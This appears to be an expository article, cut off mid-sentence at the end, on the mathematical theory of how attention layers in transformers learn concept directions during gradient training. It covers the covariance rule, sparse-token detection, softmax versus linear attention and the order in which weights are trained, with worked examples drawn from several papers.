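# How attention layers learn concept directions during training

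## Concept directions and the gradient that moves attention towards them

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and computes a prediction from them. Almost all current language models are transformers. Their central component is the attention layer, which forms a weighted average of the items. The weights depend on the items themselves and on a large number of adjustable parameters. These parameters start at zero or at random values, and training changes them in small steps to improve the predictions.

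It is hard to see how training produces a particular attention pattern in a large model, so theorists study small models that they can solve exactly or almost exactly. They build artificial data from known components, only some of which determine the right answer, and calculate how far the model's parameters point towards each component during training. They want to understand whether training gives real language models internal features that people can interpret and that still work on new inputs, or features that only fit the training data.

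### Tokens, attention weights and gradient descent

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an image model, a token is a small patch of the picture. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension per number. The theory relies heavily on the inner product of two vectors, a·b, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If b has length 1, a·b is how far a extends along the direction of b. It is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular.

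*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes the standard attention layer. Three trained matrices turn each token's embedding into a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. For each query, the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The layer then multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds them up, and a last matrix turns the sum into a prediction. The query and key matrices are called the query-key weights, and they determine how strongly one token attends to another. The value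 matrix and whatever comes after it are called the output weights, and they turn the attended tokens' embeddings into a prediction.

A widely studied simplification shrinks each of these groups to one vector. Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, show how it can arise from the full layer. Prompt-tuning leaves a finished transformer as it is and trains some extra vectors that stand beside the input, together (in their version) with a new readout. With a single extra vector, the query matrix, the key matrix and that vector enter the scores only as a product, so one vector q can stand for all three. A vector w does the work of the output weights. For an input with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the model is then

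f = w · Σₖ sₖxₖ, with sₖ = exp(q·xₖ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ).

Theorists often write the attention weights as s = softmax(Xq), where the rows of X are the tokens. When q is zero, every token has the same weight and the model takes a plain average. The sign of the model's output f is the predicted class, +1 or −1. This model is simpler than a full attention layer because q is the same for every input, whereas in the full layer each token has its own query. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, use the same model but add a bias term and a constant β that multiplies the scores.

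Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, for instance half of (y − f)², where y is the correct label. The gradient of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes when each parameter changes. Gradient descent computes this list, moves every parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again. With the squared loss, one step on one example changes q by

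η (y − f) ∂f/∂q,

where η is the step size and ∂f/∂q is the list of rates at which f changes with the entries of q. The factor y − f is just the error, positive when the output is too low and negative when it is too high. Everything specific to attention sits in ∂f/∂q.

### Tokens as sums of concepts

To follow q and w through training one has to assume something about what the tokens look like. The sparse concept model is one such assumption:

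x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of the matrix M form the dictionary, a fixed collection of vectors with one for each hidden concept. The list z records which concepts are present in the token, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. It is sparse, meaning that almost all of its entries are 0. The last term, ξ, is random noise. Multiplying M by z adds up the dictionary vectors for the concepts that are present. Each column of M is therefore a concept direction, a fixed vector that becomes part of a token's embedding whenever the concept is present. *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of "Dog", whose vector would be [Animal] + [Mammal] and so on, and "Ferrari", whose vector would be [Cars] + [Italian] and so on. With a dictionary of just these four concepts, in that order, z would be (1, 1, 0,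 0) for "Dog" and (0, 0, 1, 1) for "Ferrari".

Papers differ in the details. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, study networks without attention that learn from unlabelled images by matching two altered copies of the same picture. They allow entries of z to be −1 as well as 0 or 1, and they make all dictionary vectors perpendicular. Bu and colleagues give each concept that matters for the task a pair of vectors with opposite meanings. The two vectors in a pair have a positive inner product, and vectors of different concepts are perpendicular.

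In Wen and Li's model, the noise vector is much longer than the concept part, but it is spread over a great many dimensions. Along any one dictionary direction it contributes at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of concepts. The contribution of a concept that is present does not shrink as d grows. The noise vectors of two different samples are also almost perpendicular to each other, or as Wen and Li put it, the noise is "individual to each sample".

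### Why researchers think of concepts as directions

The sparse concept model would be little more than a mathematical convenience if trained networks did not store concepts as directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that they do. In the formal version in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a network's hidden state (the vector it computes at an intermediate stage) is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which the hidden state would have large components along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak at the same time.

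The older evidence comes from word vectors, which various methods compute from which words appear near each other in text. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied ambiguous words such as "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They proved that, for text that follows a certain random model, the vector of such a word approaches an average of the vectors its separate senses would have, weighted by how frequent each sense is. They tested this on real text by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words. With vectors from GloVe, a common method, the cosine between the merged word's vector and the predicted one was 0.91 for a thousand pairs and 0.77 for thirty thousand. They also wrote every word vector as a sum of a few out of roughly 2,000 shared "atoms", plus an error. This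 is nearly the same as the sparse concept model, except that the coefficients need not be 0 or 1.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects findings for and against the hypothesis in transformers. One of them concerns a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues examined in 2023. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to hidden states, recovered whether a stone was black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers probed instead for "my stone or your stone", accuracy reached 99%. So the model did have a linear direction, but for a different concept from the one a human observer would have tried first. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, researchers raised the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's output shifted towards the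 bridge.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why training might favour directions. Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can manipulate a linear direction with little distortion. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their hidden states, which preserves a direction better than a length. The paper says it is almost certainly false that all concepts are represented as directions. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues also cite work that found linear relations between words that often occurred together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not between words that rarely did, such as a company and its chief executive.

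Lee and colleagues also stress that a probe can show that a concept is readable from a hidden state, but it takes an intervention to show that the network uses the concept to compute its output. Much of this literature blurs that distinction. The solvable models assume that the tokens contain the concept directions, which leaves open whether the trained weights come to use them. The theorems about these models therefore apply, at best, to those concepts in real models for which the assumption is roughly true.

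### Measuring what the weights have learnt

Wen and Li write a neuron's weight vector as a sum of components along the dictionary directions, plus components in the remaining directions. The component along a given direction is the projection coefficient, and for a direction of length 1 it is the inner product of the weight vector and the direction. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the direction, which is the projection coefficient divided by the length of the weight vector. Alignment can therefore change while the projection coefficient stays the same. For example, the weight vector (3, 4, 0) has a projection coefficient of 3 on the first axis and an alignment of 0.6, while (3, 4, 12) has the same coefficient but an alignment of 3/13, or about 0.23.

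Weights can also fit the training data by the wrong means. A spurious direction goes with the label in the training data but plays no part in the rule that the model should learn. Suppose that the favourable film reviews in a training set come mostly from one newspaper. The direction for the newspaper's name is then spurious, and a model that relies on it will do well until the paper dislikes a film. Noise memorisation is different, because no concept is involved at all: the model fits a training example through that example's own ξ, the random part, which does not recur in new data. (Wen and Li use the word "spurious" for their random noise as well, although it has no connection with a label.)

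### The covariance rule

Deriving ∂f/∂q takes four steps. First, let uₖ = w·xₖ, the output the model would give if token k had all the attention. f is then the average of the uₖ, weighted by attention.

The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Raising the score of token k slightly raises its weight sₖ at the rate sₖ(1 − sₖ) and lowers the weight sⱼ of every other token j at the rate sⱼsₖ.

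The effect on f of raising that one score is therefore sₖuₖ(1 − sₖ) − Σ sⱼsₖuⱼ, where the sum runs over the other tokens. Collecting terms gives sₖuₖ − sₖ Σⱼ sⱼuⱼ, with the sum now over all tokens, which is

sₖ(uₖ − f).

A token's score helps to raise the output exactly when the token on its own would give a higher output than the current average.

Finally, the score of token k is q·xₖ, so a change in q alters it at the rate xₖ. Adding up over tokens gives ∂f/∂q = Σₖ sₖ(uₖ − f)xₖ. The part of this that lies along a direction c of length 1 is

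c·∂f/∂q = Σₖ sₖ (w·xₖ − f)(c·xₖ).

This is the covariance, with the attention weights as probabilities, between how much of c a token holds and how much the token adds to the output. The terms sₖ(w·xₖ − f) add up to zero, so subtracting the average of c·xₖ from the last factor doesn't change the result and gives the standard covariance formula. If tokens with more c tend to give an above-average output, a step that raises f will also raise q's projection on c, and attention will shift towards tokens that hold c.

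Agarwal and colleagues derive the same expression for the full layer, using the loss instead of the output. This reverses the signs, so a token loses attention if its value would raise the loss more than average. Barnfield and colleagues arrive at the rule in matrix form. In their training procedure, the first update that moves q contains each example's token matrix twice, with a matrix between the two copies that subtracts the average token. This product gives the covariance at equal attention weights, which the update averages over the training examples with a factor for each example's error.

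### Four tokens

Take an input with four tokens and q = 0, so each attention weight is 1/4. The first token is a concept direction c, the second is a spurious direction c′, and the other two are blank (zero vectors). Let c and c′ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the correct label be +1.

Suppose w has a component of 1 on c and 0.2 on c′. The output is f = (1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.3. Only the first token contains c, so the projection on c changes in proportion to ¼ × (1 − 0.3) = +0.175. Only the second token contains c′, so the projection on c′ changes in proportion to ¼ × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.025. If the component on c′ is 0.8 instead, the output is 0.45 and both projections grow.

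| Component of w on c′ | Output f | Change along c | Change along c′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | +0.1750 | −0.0250 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | +0.1375 | +0.0875 |

The spurious token's output is positive in both rows, so it pushes the prediction towards the correct label. In the first row it still loses attention, because its output of 0.2 is below the average of the four tokens. If the output weights have a component a on c′, that average is (1 + a)/4, which is less than a when a exceeds 1/3. So in this example the spurious direction becomes stronger in q when a is above 1/3 and weaker when a is below it.

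The comparison changes once attention starts to move. If the component on c′ is still 0.8 and q has reached 2c, the first token has an attention weight of 0.71 and the output is 0.79, so the spurious token is barely above the average. Its direction grows at only about +0.001, against +0.15 for c. At q = 5c the output is 0.985, above 0.8, and the change along c′ is slightly negative. The example keeps w fixed, but w also moves in real training, so this result may not carry over.

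At q = 5c the change along c is also small, about +0.014. This is because the first token already has 98% of the attention, which leaves little spread for the covariance, and not because of a problem with c. *Echo* (2026), a paper on associative recall in sequence models, proves as a corollary that, in general, highly concentrated attention suppresses the gradient with respect to the query.

The derivative is zero when w is zero, whatever the tokens contain, because every w·xₖ and f are then zero. Attention therefore cannot begin to learn until the output weights are nonzero. Barnfield and colleagues start both vectors at zero. In their first step, w picks up part of the signal and q does not change; the second step turns q towards the signal. Oymak and colleagues use the same order.

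The gradient along c is also zero if all tokens hold c in equal amount, because c·xₖ is then the same for every k and a constant has zero covariance with anything. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax attention weights unchanged, so moving q along c would not reduce the loss, however strongly c correlated with the label. If instead a fraction ζ of the tokens hold c, each adding the same amount a to the output, and the rest are blank, the covariance at equal attention is aζ(1 − ζ). This is largest when half of the tokens hold c and approaches zero as ζ approaches 0 or 1.

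### From one example to a training set

In training, the change in q is an average of contributions from many examples, each multiplied by that example's error. For an example with label −1, the error is normally negative, so attention moves towards tokens that lower the output. Whether q ends up with a large projection on a given direction depends on whether the examples' contributions move it the same way along that direction.

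In the basic setting that Oymak and colleagues study, a fraction ζ of the tokens in each example equal q⋆ + y·w⋆, where y is the label, and the rest are noise. The vector w⋆ distinguishes the two classes, while q⋆ is the same in both and only marks a token as relevant. In their illustration, q⋆ stands for "this patch shows a bird" and w⋆ for the difference between two kinds of bird. When the gradient is averaged over the whole data distribution, the first step sets w to a multiple of w⋆. The second step sets q to a multiple of q⋆, with no w⋆ component, provided that q⋆ and w⋆ are perpendicular.

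The covariance rule explains this through the signs of the factors. A relevant token's output w·x and the error both have the sign of y, so their product is positive in both classes and every example raises the projection on q⋆. Along w⋆, the product has a third factor with the sign of y, from the token's own content, so the contributions of the two classes cancel. The size of the step along q⋆ contains the factor ζ − ζ², as expected.

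In the exact formula, q also takes on a component along w⋆ if q⋆ and w⋆ are not perpendicular, which Oymak and colleagues treat as undesired. If the first step on w was too large, the output overshoots the label and the error changes sign, which can move q along −q⋆, away from the relevant tokens. A small enough first step avoids this and also limits the unwanted component along w⋆.

Noise behaves differently from both because averaging over examples shrinks it. Let each of n training examples, all with label +1, have one token c + ξ and three blank tokens, with a new ξ in every example. Let w = c, and let every ξ be perpendicular to c. The output is 1/4 each time, so the error is 3/4, and ∂f/∂q is 3/16 × (c + ξ). With the squared loss, each example therefore contributes 9/64 × (c + ξ), times the step size η, to the average change in q. This gives the concept and the noise in the same token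 equal weight. The contributions along c are identical across examples, so the projection coefficient on c is the same for any n. The average of the noise vectors shrinks as n grows if they are nearly perpendicular to each other, as in Wen and Li's model. If each ξ has length 10, the averaged noise has length 10/√n, and the alignment of q with c is 1/√(1 + 100/n), which is about 0.10 for a single example, 0.71 for a hundred and 0.995 for ten thousand.

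The noise that remains in q raises attention only on the training examples. Up to a common factor, the token that holds c scores 1 + 100/n in a training example and about 1 in a new example, because the new example's noise is perpendicular to the noise in the training examples. With n = 100 training examples, half of the training score comes from memorised noise.

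## Finding a weak signal hidden in a few tokens

Barnfield and colleagues apply the single-query attention model to a detection problem. Their motivating example is finding lesions in CT scans. Most scans have no lesion, and when there is one, it fills only a few patches and can be anywhere in the image. A classifier has to find those patches before it can use them.

In the data model, each example has L tokens with d entries each. In a negative example, every entry is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A positive example has the same kind of noise but adds the vector θξ to R of its tokens, at positions that change from example to example. The unit vector ξ is the only concept direction in the data, and θ is its strength. A fraction π of the examples are positive. The signal is much smaller than the noise. In 1,000 dimensions, a token's noise has a length of about 32,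 while the simulations use values of θ between 2 and 6.

### Why averaging needs a signal of order √L

Barnfield and colleagues compare attention with two linear classifiers. The simpler one averages the tokens and applies a weight vector to the average. For a positive example, this average contains a signal of θR/L along ξ. Averaging L tokens reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θR/√L.

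If both classes are equally common, this classifier's lowest possible error is Φ(−θR/(2√L)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With one informative token among 1,000, that error is 47% at θ = 5 and 31% at θ = 31.6. If R stays fixed and θ grows more slowly than √L, the error approaches that of always guessing the more common class.

The other classifier joins the tokens into one long vector of Ld entries and learns separate weights for each position. This would help if the signal appeared more often in certain positions. When all positions are equally likely to contain the signal, the best weights are the same at every position, and the ratio is again θR/√L.

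### When one token outweighs the rest

Attention can do better because it doesn't have to average over all the noise. Suppose that q points exactly along ξ and has length ρ, that the constant β in front of the scores is 1, and that one token is informative. Ignoring its own noise, this token has a score of ρθ and contributes e^(ρθ) to the softmax sum. A noise token has a score of ρg, where g is a standard normal number, and e^(ρg) has a mean of e^(ρ²/2). Together the L − 1 noise tokens contribute about L·e^(ρ²/2). The informative token outweighs them when

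θ > (log L)/ρ + ρ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at ρ = √(2 log L), where it equals √(2 log L). Making q longer than this doesn't lower the requirement. For longer q, the formula for the mean depends on extreme values of g that almost never occur among L tokens, and the noise sum is close to its largest term. The largest of L standard normal numbers is about √(2 log L), so the informative token outweighs the noise if θ is above that.

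This agrees with Proposition 3 of Barnfield and colleagues. For fixed R, the best possible test error of the attention classifier goes to zero as L grows if θ/√(2 log L) stays above a constant greater than 1. Their proof takes the norm of q to infinity, so the softmax picks the token with the highest score. In a negative example this is a noise token with a projection of about √(2 log L) on ξ, and in a positive example it is an informative token with a projection of about θ. A threshold halfway between these projections separates the classes.

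As L grows from 1,000 to a million tokens, √(2 log L) rises from 3.7 to 5.3, while √L rises from 32 to 1,000. But the proposition applies in the limit of long sequences. With L = 1,000, R = 1, θ = 5 and equally common classes, a classifier that picks the highest-scoring token in this way is still wrong about 9% of the time, because the noise in the informative token sometimes cancels much of the signal.

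The advantage also depends on the softmax. Barnfield and colleagues replace it with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 based only on that token's score, with a positive weight at a score of zero. Perfect classification then requires a signal of order √L again, because every noise token keeps a noticeable weight and the informative token's weight cannot exceed 1, however high its score.

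### Two gradient steps

All of this assumes that q already points along ξ. To find out whether training aligns q with ξ, Barnfield and colleagues split the data into two sets, of n₀ and n₁ examples. They let d, n₀ and n₁ grow together at fixed ratios α₀ = n₀/d and α₁ = n₁/d, and keep L, R and θ constant. The loss can be any convex function of the label times the output, such as the logistic or the squared loss.

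All parameters start at zero, so the first gradient step leaves q unchanged. On the first set, it adds the average token of each positive example to the output weights w and subtracts that of each negative example. In the limit, the alignment of w with ξ is

1/√(1 + L/(α₀(πθR)²)).

For one of their simulations (L = 10, R = 3, π = 0.2, θ = 6), this gives 0.75 for α₀ = 1 and 0.96 for α₀ = 10. With 1,000 tokens instead of 10, it would be only 0.11 for α₀ = 1, because w still learns from plain averages at this stage.

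The second step, on the same examples, moves q. Theorem 1 states that the lengths of w and q and their projection coefficients on ξ converge to fixed numbers, for which the paper gives explicit formulas. Up to a positive factor, the projection of q on ξ is

π p₊ [(L − 1) + θ²(R − R²/L)] − (1 − π) p₋ (L − 1).

With the logistic loss, p₊ and p₋ are the average probabilities that the model assigns to the wrong class in positive and negative examples after the first step. (The theorem as printed lacks the factor π on the signal term, and the paper's separate condition for the sign lacks the factor L − 1 for negative examples. The expression here follows the derivation in the paper's appendix.)

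The term θ²(R − R²/L) comes from the signal. It equals θ²Lζ(1 − ζ), where ζ = R/L is the share of informative tokens, so it depends on ζ in the same way as the covariance rule. The terms with L − 1 come from the noise. In every example, some noise tokens point along w by chance and raise the output. Positive examples therefore move q towards w, and negative examples move it away. Since w already contains some of ξ, negative examples also move q away from ξ.

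If positive examples are rare and the signal is weak, the negative examples can outweigh the positive ones. With L = 10, R = 1, θ = 2, π = 0.1 and a first step so small that both error probabilities are still about 1/2, the positive examples contribute 0.63 and the negative examples −4.05, so q turns towards −ξ. Attention then gives less weight to the tokens that carry the signal. Barnfield and colleagues point out that a large first step on the bias b prevents this when π is below 1/2. If that step takes b to −4, the model already classifies negative examples confidently, and their error probability p₋ drops to about 0.02. The contributions become about 1.24 and −0.15, and q turns towards ξ.

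With more data, the alignment of q with ξ approaches 1 in absolute value:

|cosine| = 1 − C/α₀ + smaller terms,

where C depends on the loss, L, R, θ and the step sizes. The rate matches the earlier example of averaged noise, where the cosine for n training examples was 1/√(1 + 100/n), or about 1 − 50/n for large n. In simulations with d = 1,000 and ten repetitions, the measured cosines of both w and q lay close to the predicted curves.

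The corollary concerns only the direction of q. By the calculation above, a signal near the threshold stands out only if β times the length of q also reaches about √(2 log L). Whether it does depends on β and the size of the second step.

Oymak and colleagues had proved a similar result two years earlier for their easier data, whose relevant tokens contain no noise. After the steps on w and q, they take a third step, on w again, using a separate set of examples for each step. If q⋆ and w⋆ are perpendicular and the noise has variance 1, the test error is at most about 2T·exp(−cQ²), where T is the number of tokens, Q is the length of q⋆ and c is an unspecified constant. This bound becomes small once Q exceeds a multiple of √(log T), so the required signal grows as slowly as in Proposition 3. Their guarantee needs on the order of d(Q/(ζW))⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where W is the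 length of w⋆, so it requires more examples when q⋆ is longer.

They also ran the procedure on 500 simulated examples, each with 500 tokens in 50 dimensions, where a tenth of the tokens were relevant. Their formula gives an error of about 38% for the averaging classifier here, whereas the error of attention fell towards zero as q⋆ became longer.

### Test error and capacity

In the last stage of their procedure, Barnfield and colleagues hold q fixed and fully optimise w and b on the second set of examples. The problem is now linear because the weighted average of the tokens no longer changes. They derive the exact limits of the training loss and the test error for all three classifiers.

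With the squared loss and no regularisation, each classifier's test error is a constant plus a term proportional to 1/α₁. The two linear classifiers have the same constant, but the second term is L times larger for the flattened input, which has L times as many weights to estimate. For attention, the constant depends on the alignment of q. It is lower than for the linear classifiers when the alignment is moderate or good, but it can be higher when the alignment is poor. A badly trained attention layer can therefore have a higher test error than plain averaging, even with unlimited data for the output layer.

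In the paper's simulation (L = 10, R = 1, π = 0.5, θ = 5, d = 1,000), trained attention had a lower test error than both linear classifiers. The lowest error a linear classifier can achieve here is 21%, according to the averaging formula. A classifier that always picked the token with the largest projection on ξ would have an error of about 2%, although attention trained for two gradient steps may not reach that level.

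Barnfield and colleagues also derive formulas for each classifier's capacity, the largest number of training examples per dimension that it can typically separate without error. The formulas are a conjecture because the derivation includes a heuristic step, but they fit simulations with L = 2, R = 1, θ = 2, π = 0.3 and d = 2,000, in which q had length 1 and an alignment of 0.99. The flattened classifier had the highest capacity, followed by attention and then averaging.

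A classifier can have a high capacity without having learnt the signal. The flattened classifier has exactly L times the capacity of averaging, only because it has L times as many weights, but it needs more data to generalise. Its extra capacity lets it memorise noise. Comparing attention with averaging is more informative because both fit d weights and a bias at this stage. Attention separates more examples in this setting because its weighted averages contain more of the signal, but its capacity can fall below that of averaging if q is poorly aligned.

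### Separate directions for finding and reading

In this detection problem, ξ both marks a token as informative and determines the label, so w and q should both point along it. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) uses separate directions for these two roles. One token, at a random position, has mean √(d/2)·k⋆, and all others have mean zero. The correct output is the projection of that token on v⋆, plus noise. Here k⋆ and v⋆ are perpendicular unit vectors.

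They illustrate this with a two-sentence text in which only the sentiment of the second sentence matters. The direction k⋆ would stand for "a sentiment word in the second sentence", and v⋆ for whether a word is positive or negative. Sentiment words in the first sentence also have a component along v⋆, but they should not affect the answer.

Flattening the input fails here for the same reason as before. If the token's variance is 1/2 and its position is uniformly random among ten, the best linear predictor explains only 5% of the explainable variance, and this share approaches zero as L grows.

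Marion and colleagues replace the softmax with the function erf, which rises from −1 to 1, and apply it to each token's score separately so that they can compute the expected loss in closed form. They multiply the scores by a factor λ. When the query vector k equals k⋆ and the output vector v equals v⋆, the prediction approaches the best possible one if L ≪ 1/λ² ≪ d. The relevant token's score is then so high that its weight is close to 1, and the other scores are so small that their contributions add up to almost nothing.

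This is consistent with the failure of per-token weights in the detection problem. The signal here has length √(d/2), comparable to a token's whole noise vector, whereas θ in the detection problem stays fixed as d grows. The negative result also covers only functions that are positive at a score of zero, and erf is zero there. With k = v = ξ in the detection problem, the noise tokens' total contribution would vary by about λ√L. If λ is about 1/θ, the informative token contributes on the order of θ, which exceeds this noise only when θ is above about L^(1/4). For a million tokens, that threshold is 32, compared with 1,000 for averaging and 5.3 for softmax attention.

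Marion and colleagues study training by projected gradient descent on the population risk. Each step uses the exact average over the data distribution, as if the training set were infinite, and then rescales k and v to length 1. They prove in Theorem 5 that, with a constant λ and a small enough step size, k and v converge to k⋆ and v⋆, or to −k⋆ and −v⋆, which give the same predictions. At the starting point, k must be perpendicular to both v and v⋆, and v must be perpendicular to k⋆. The theorem holds for all such starting points except a set of probability zero.

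Nobody could choose such a starting point in practice, because the conditions involve the unknown vectors k⋆ and v⋆. Random vectors in high dimension nearly satisfy these conditions, with cosines of about 0.05 for d = 400, but the theorem doesn't cover starting points that are only close. For other starting points, the only evidence is experimental. With d = 400 and L = 10, thirty runs from random points recovered both directions when λ decreased slowly during training. Recovery was unreliable when λ was constant.

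In these runs, v aligned with v⋆ much faster than k aligned with k⋆. The output weights learned first here too, although Marion and colleagues trained both vectors at every step and initialized them randomly instead of at zero.

### Why softmax beats linear attention

Many theoretical analyses replace the softmax with a linear function to simplify the mathematics. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) work out what this simplification loses in single-location regression. They use a weaker signal than before. The relevant token's projection on k⋆ is higher by √ν standard deviations of the noise, where ν does not grow with the dimension.

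The softmax is exactly the right function for this task. Let χ be a token's projection on k⋆, which has standard normal noise. A given value of χ is e^(√ν·χ − ν/2) times as likely for the relevant token as for any other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token k is the relevant one, given all the projections, is e^(√ν·χₖ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, which is a softmax of scores proportional to χ. The best prediction under squared loss weights each token's projection on v⋆ by this probability. Softmax attention computes this prediction when its query vector is the right multiple of k⋆ and its output vector is v⋆.

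Linear attention gives each token a weight of 1 + χ, up to scaling, so an informative token's weight grows only in proportion to its score, and the noise tokens never lose their influence. As ν grows, the error of linear attention falls like 1/ν, while the error of softmax attention falls exponentially. Duranthon and colleagues also study a variant in which all tokens are pure noise and the relevant token is the one with the largest projection on k⋆. The table gives values computed from their formulas, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

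| Task | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted token, L = 10, ν = 25 | 0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Largest projection, L = 10 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Largest projection, L = 100 | 0.93 | 0 |
| No marker (ν = 0), L equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

In the last row nothing marks the relevant token, so the gap comes from normalisation alone. The softmax divides by the sum over the tokens, so it adapts to the input's length, but linear attention must use one scale for all lengths. Numerical results for two other functions separate this effect from that of the exponential. A shifted erf, applied to each token separately, performs worse when lengths vary. A normalised version of softplus, which grows only linearly for large scores, handles varying lengths but falls further behind the softmax as L increases.

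For all these functions, the best vectors found numerically pointed exactly along k⋆ and v⋆. Even with perfect alignment, predictions can be poor, as in the third row, where linear attention has an error of 0.93.

Oymak and colleagues construct an even simpler dataset on which linear attention fails. The irrelevant tokens equal −Δ(q⋆ − y·w⋆) in half of the examples and zero in the other half. Suppose q⋆ and w⋆ are perpendicular unit vectors, used as the query and output vectors. Linear attention then gives each nonzero irrelevant token a negative weight, which reverses the correct label information in the token. If Δ is large enough, these tokens outweigh the relevant ones. Linear attention cannot exceed 75% accuracy on this data with any choice of vectors, while softmax attention, whose weights are never negative, can classify every example correctly.

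The formulas in the table assume that training finds the best parameters. For finite training sets, Duranthon and colleagues use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and check its predictions against numerical optimisation from random starting points. With three tokens, softmax attention had a lower test error than linear attention in every setting they tested. It no longer reached the theoretical optimum, but it came closer as the number of examples grew.

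They also cite a 2024 study in which Shen and colleagues trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Softmax transformers and several alternatives that use less compute did about equally well on general language tests, but the softmax models were better at retrieving facts from long texts. This fits the theory, although the architectures differed in more than the function that computes the attention weights.

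### How much depends on the set-up

The detection problem has only one concept direction. Suppose instead there are m perpendicular directions and each positive example contains just one. A single query vector that covers all of them equally gives an informative token a score of only ρθ/√m, so the threshold rises from √(2 log L) to √(2m log L). For ten directions and 1,000 tokens, it rises from 3.7 to 11.8. A layer with several query vectors could avoid this by dividing the directions among them, but the theorems do not cover that case. The data also contain no spurious direction, so training can fail only by pointing q into the noise or away from ξ.

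The logarithmic threshold depends on the noise being Gaussian, which makes very large values extremely rare. If the probability of a noise value above x fell only like e^(−x), the largest of L values would grow like log L instead of √(2 log L). With still heavier tails, a sharply focused softmax would often select outliers. Softmax also matches Bayes' rule exactly only if the noise is Gaussian and has the same variance in the relevant token as in the others.

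A single query vector is enough in these tasks because a token's relevance doesn't depend on which token is attending to it. Oymak and colleagues show that a full self-attention layer can do worse. On another of their artificial datasets, a single query vector can classify perfectly, while self-attention that applies the same output weights at every position does no better than guessing. In self-attention the queries come from the tokens themselves, and the irrelevant tokens distort those queries.

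Barnfield and colleagues fit the final output weights on new examples. If they reused the first set, the output weights could fit the training labels by exploiting noise that q had memorised from it. The researchers also keep q fixed after its second step, whereas in ordinary training it would continue to move. If q has turned away from ξ, later training cannot correct it, and the output layer has to use attention weights that favour the wrong tokens.

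## Why attention moves late and then suddenly

Barnfield et al. and Oymak et al. both train the output weights before attention. They prove that this order works, but not that it is necessary. For networks without attention, theorists often use the opposite order. They take one gradient step on the first layer to find the useful features, then fully train the output layer. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the equivalent procedure for attention fails on a very simple task.

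### Detecting an unknown symbol

The model classifies strings of symbols from an alphabet of size d. The label is +1 if the string contains one particular symbol s and −1 if it doesn't, and the model has to learn which symbol s is from these labels. The symbols in a string are independent and uniformly random. After each symbol the string ends with probability 1/(d − 1), so there is no maximum length, the average length is d − 1, and each string contains s with probability 1/2.

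Each symbol has its own concept direction, a vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, and the tokens contain no noise. The model is the single-query model with a constant −1 added to the output. The vector q then simply lists one score per symbol, and w lists one output weight per symbol. If γᵢ is the total attention weight on all copies of symbol i in a string, and w̄ = Σᵢ wᵢγᵢ is the average output weight under this attention, the output is

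f = w̄ − 1.

In the solution, s has an output weight of 2 and a score far above the others, and all other symbols have an output weight of 0. If s is in the string, it gets almost all the attention and f is close to 1. If s is missing, f is exactly −1.

Training only one of the two vectors is not enough. Suppose w is fixed and only q can change, and let s be the symbol with the lowest output weight. Inserting s into a string mixes this lowest weight into the average, so the output cannot rise, however the attention is distributed. But the insertion changes the label from −1 to +1, so the model must be wrong on at least one of the two strings.

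If q is fixed instead, the symbol s with the lowest score gets less than 1/d of the attention in any string with one s and at least d other symbols. Its output weight would then have to be on the order of d to change the answer. But a string that consists only of s gives s all the attention, so the output would be on the order of d instead of 1. Although such strings have a probability of only about 1/d², their squared error is on the order of d², so the average loss doesn't shrink. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a small multiple of √d heads with fixed attention still fails, provided that the output weights aren't too large, while d heads are enough if each attends to a different symbol.

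### Why the first attention step goes astray

In Theorem 1, attention starts out uniform and w can start at any value. Training takes one step of any size on q, then finds the best possible output weights. For every alphabet of at least nine symbols, there is a symbol s for which the loss stays above a positive constant that doesn't depend on d.

The reason follows from the covariance rule. If symbol i is the target, a string that contains i has the label +1, so the error y − f is 2 − w̄. The step changes the score of i in proportion to the average, over all strings, of

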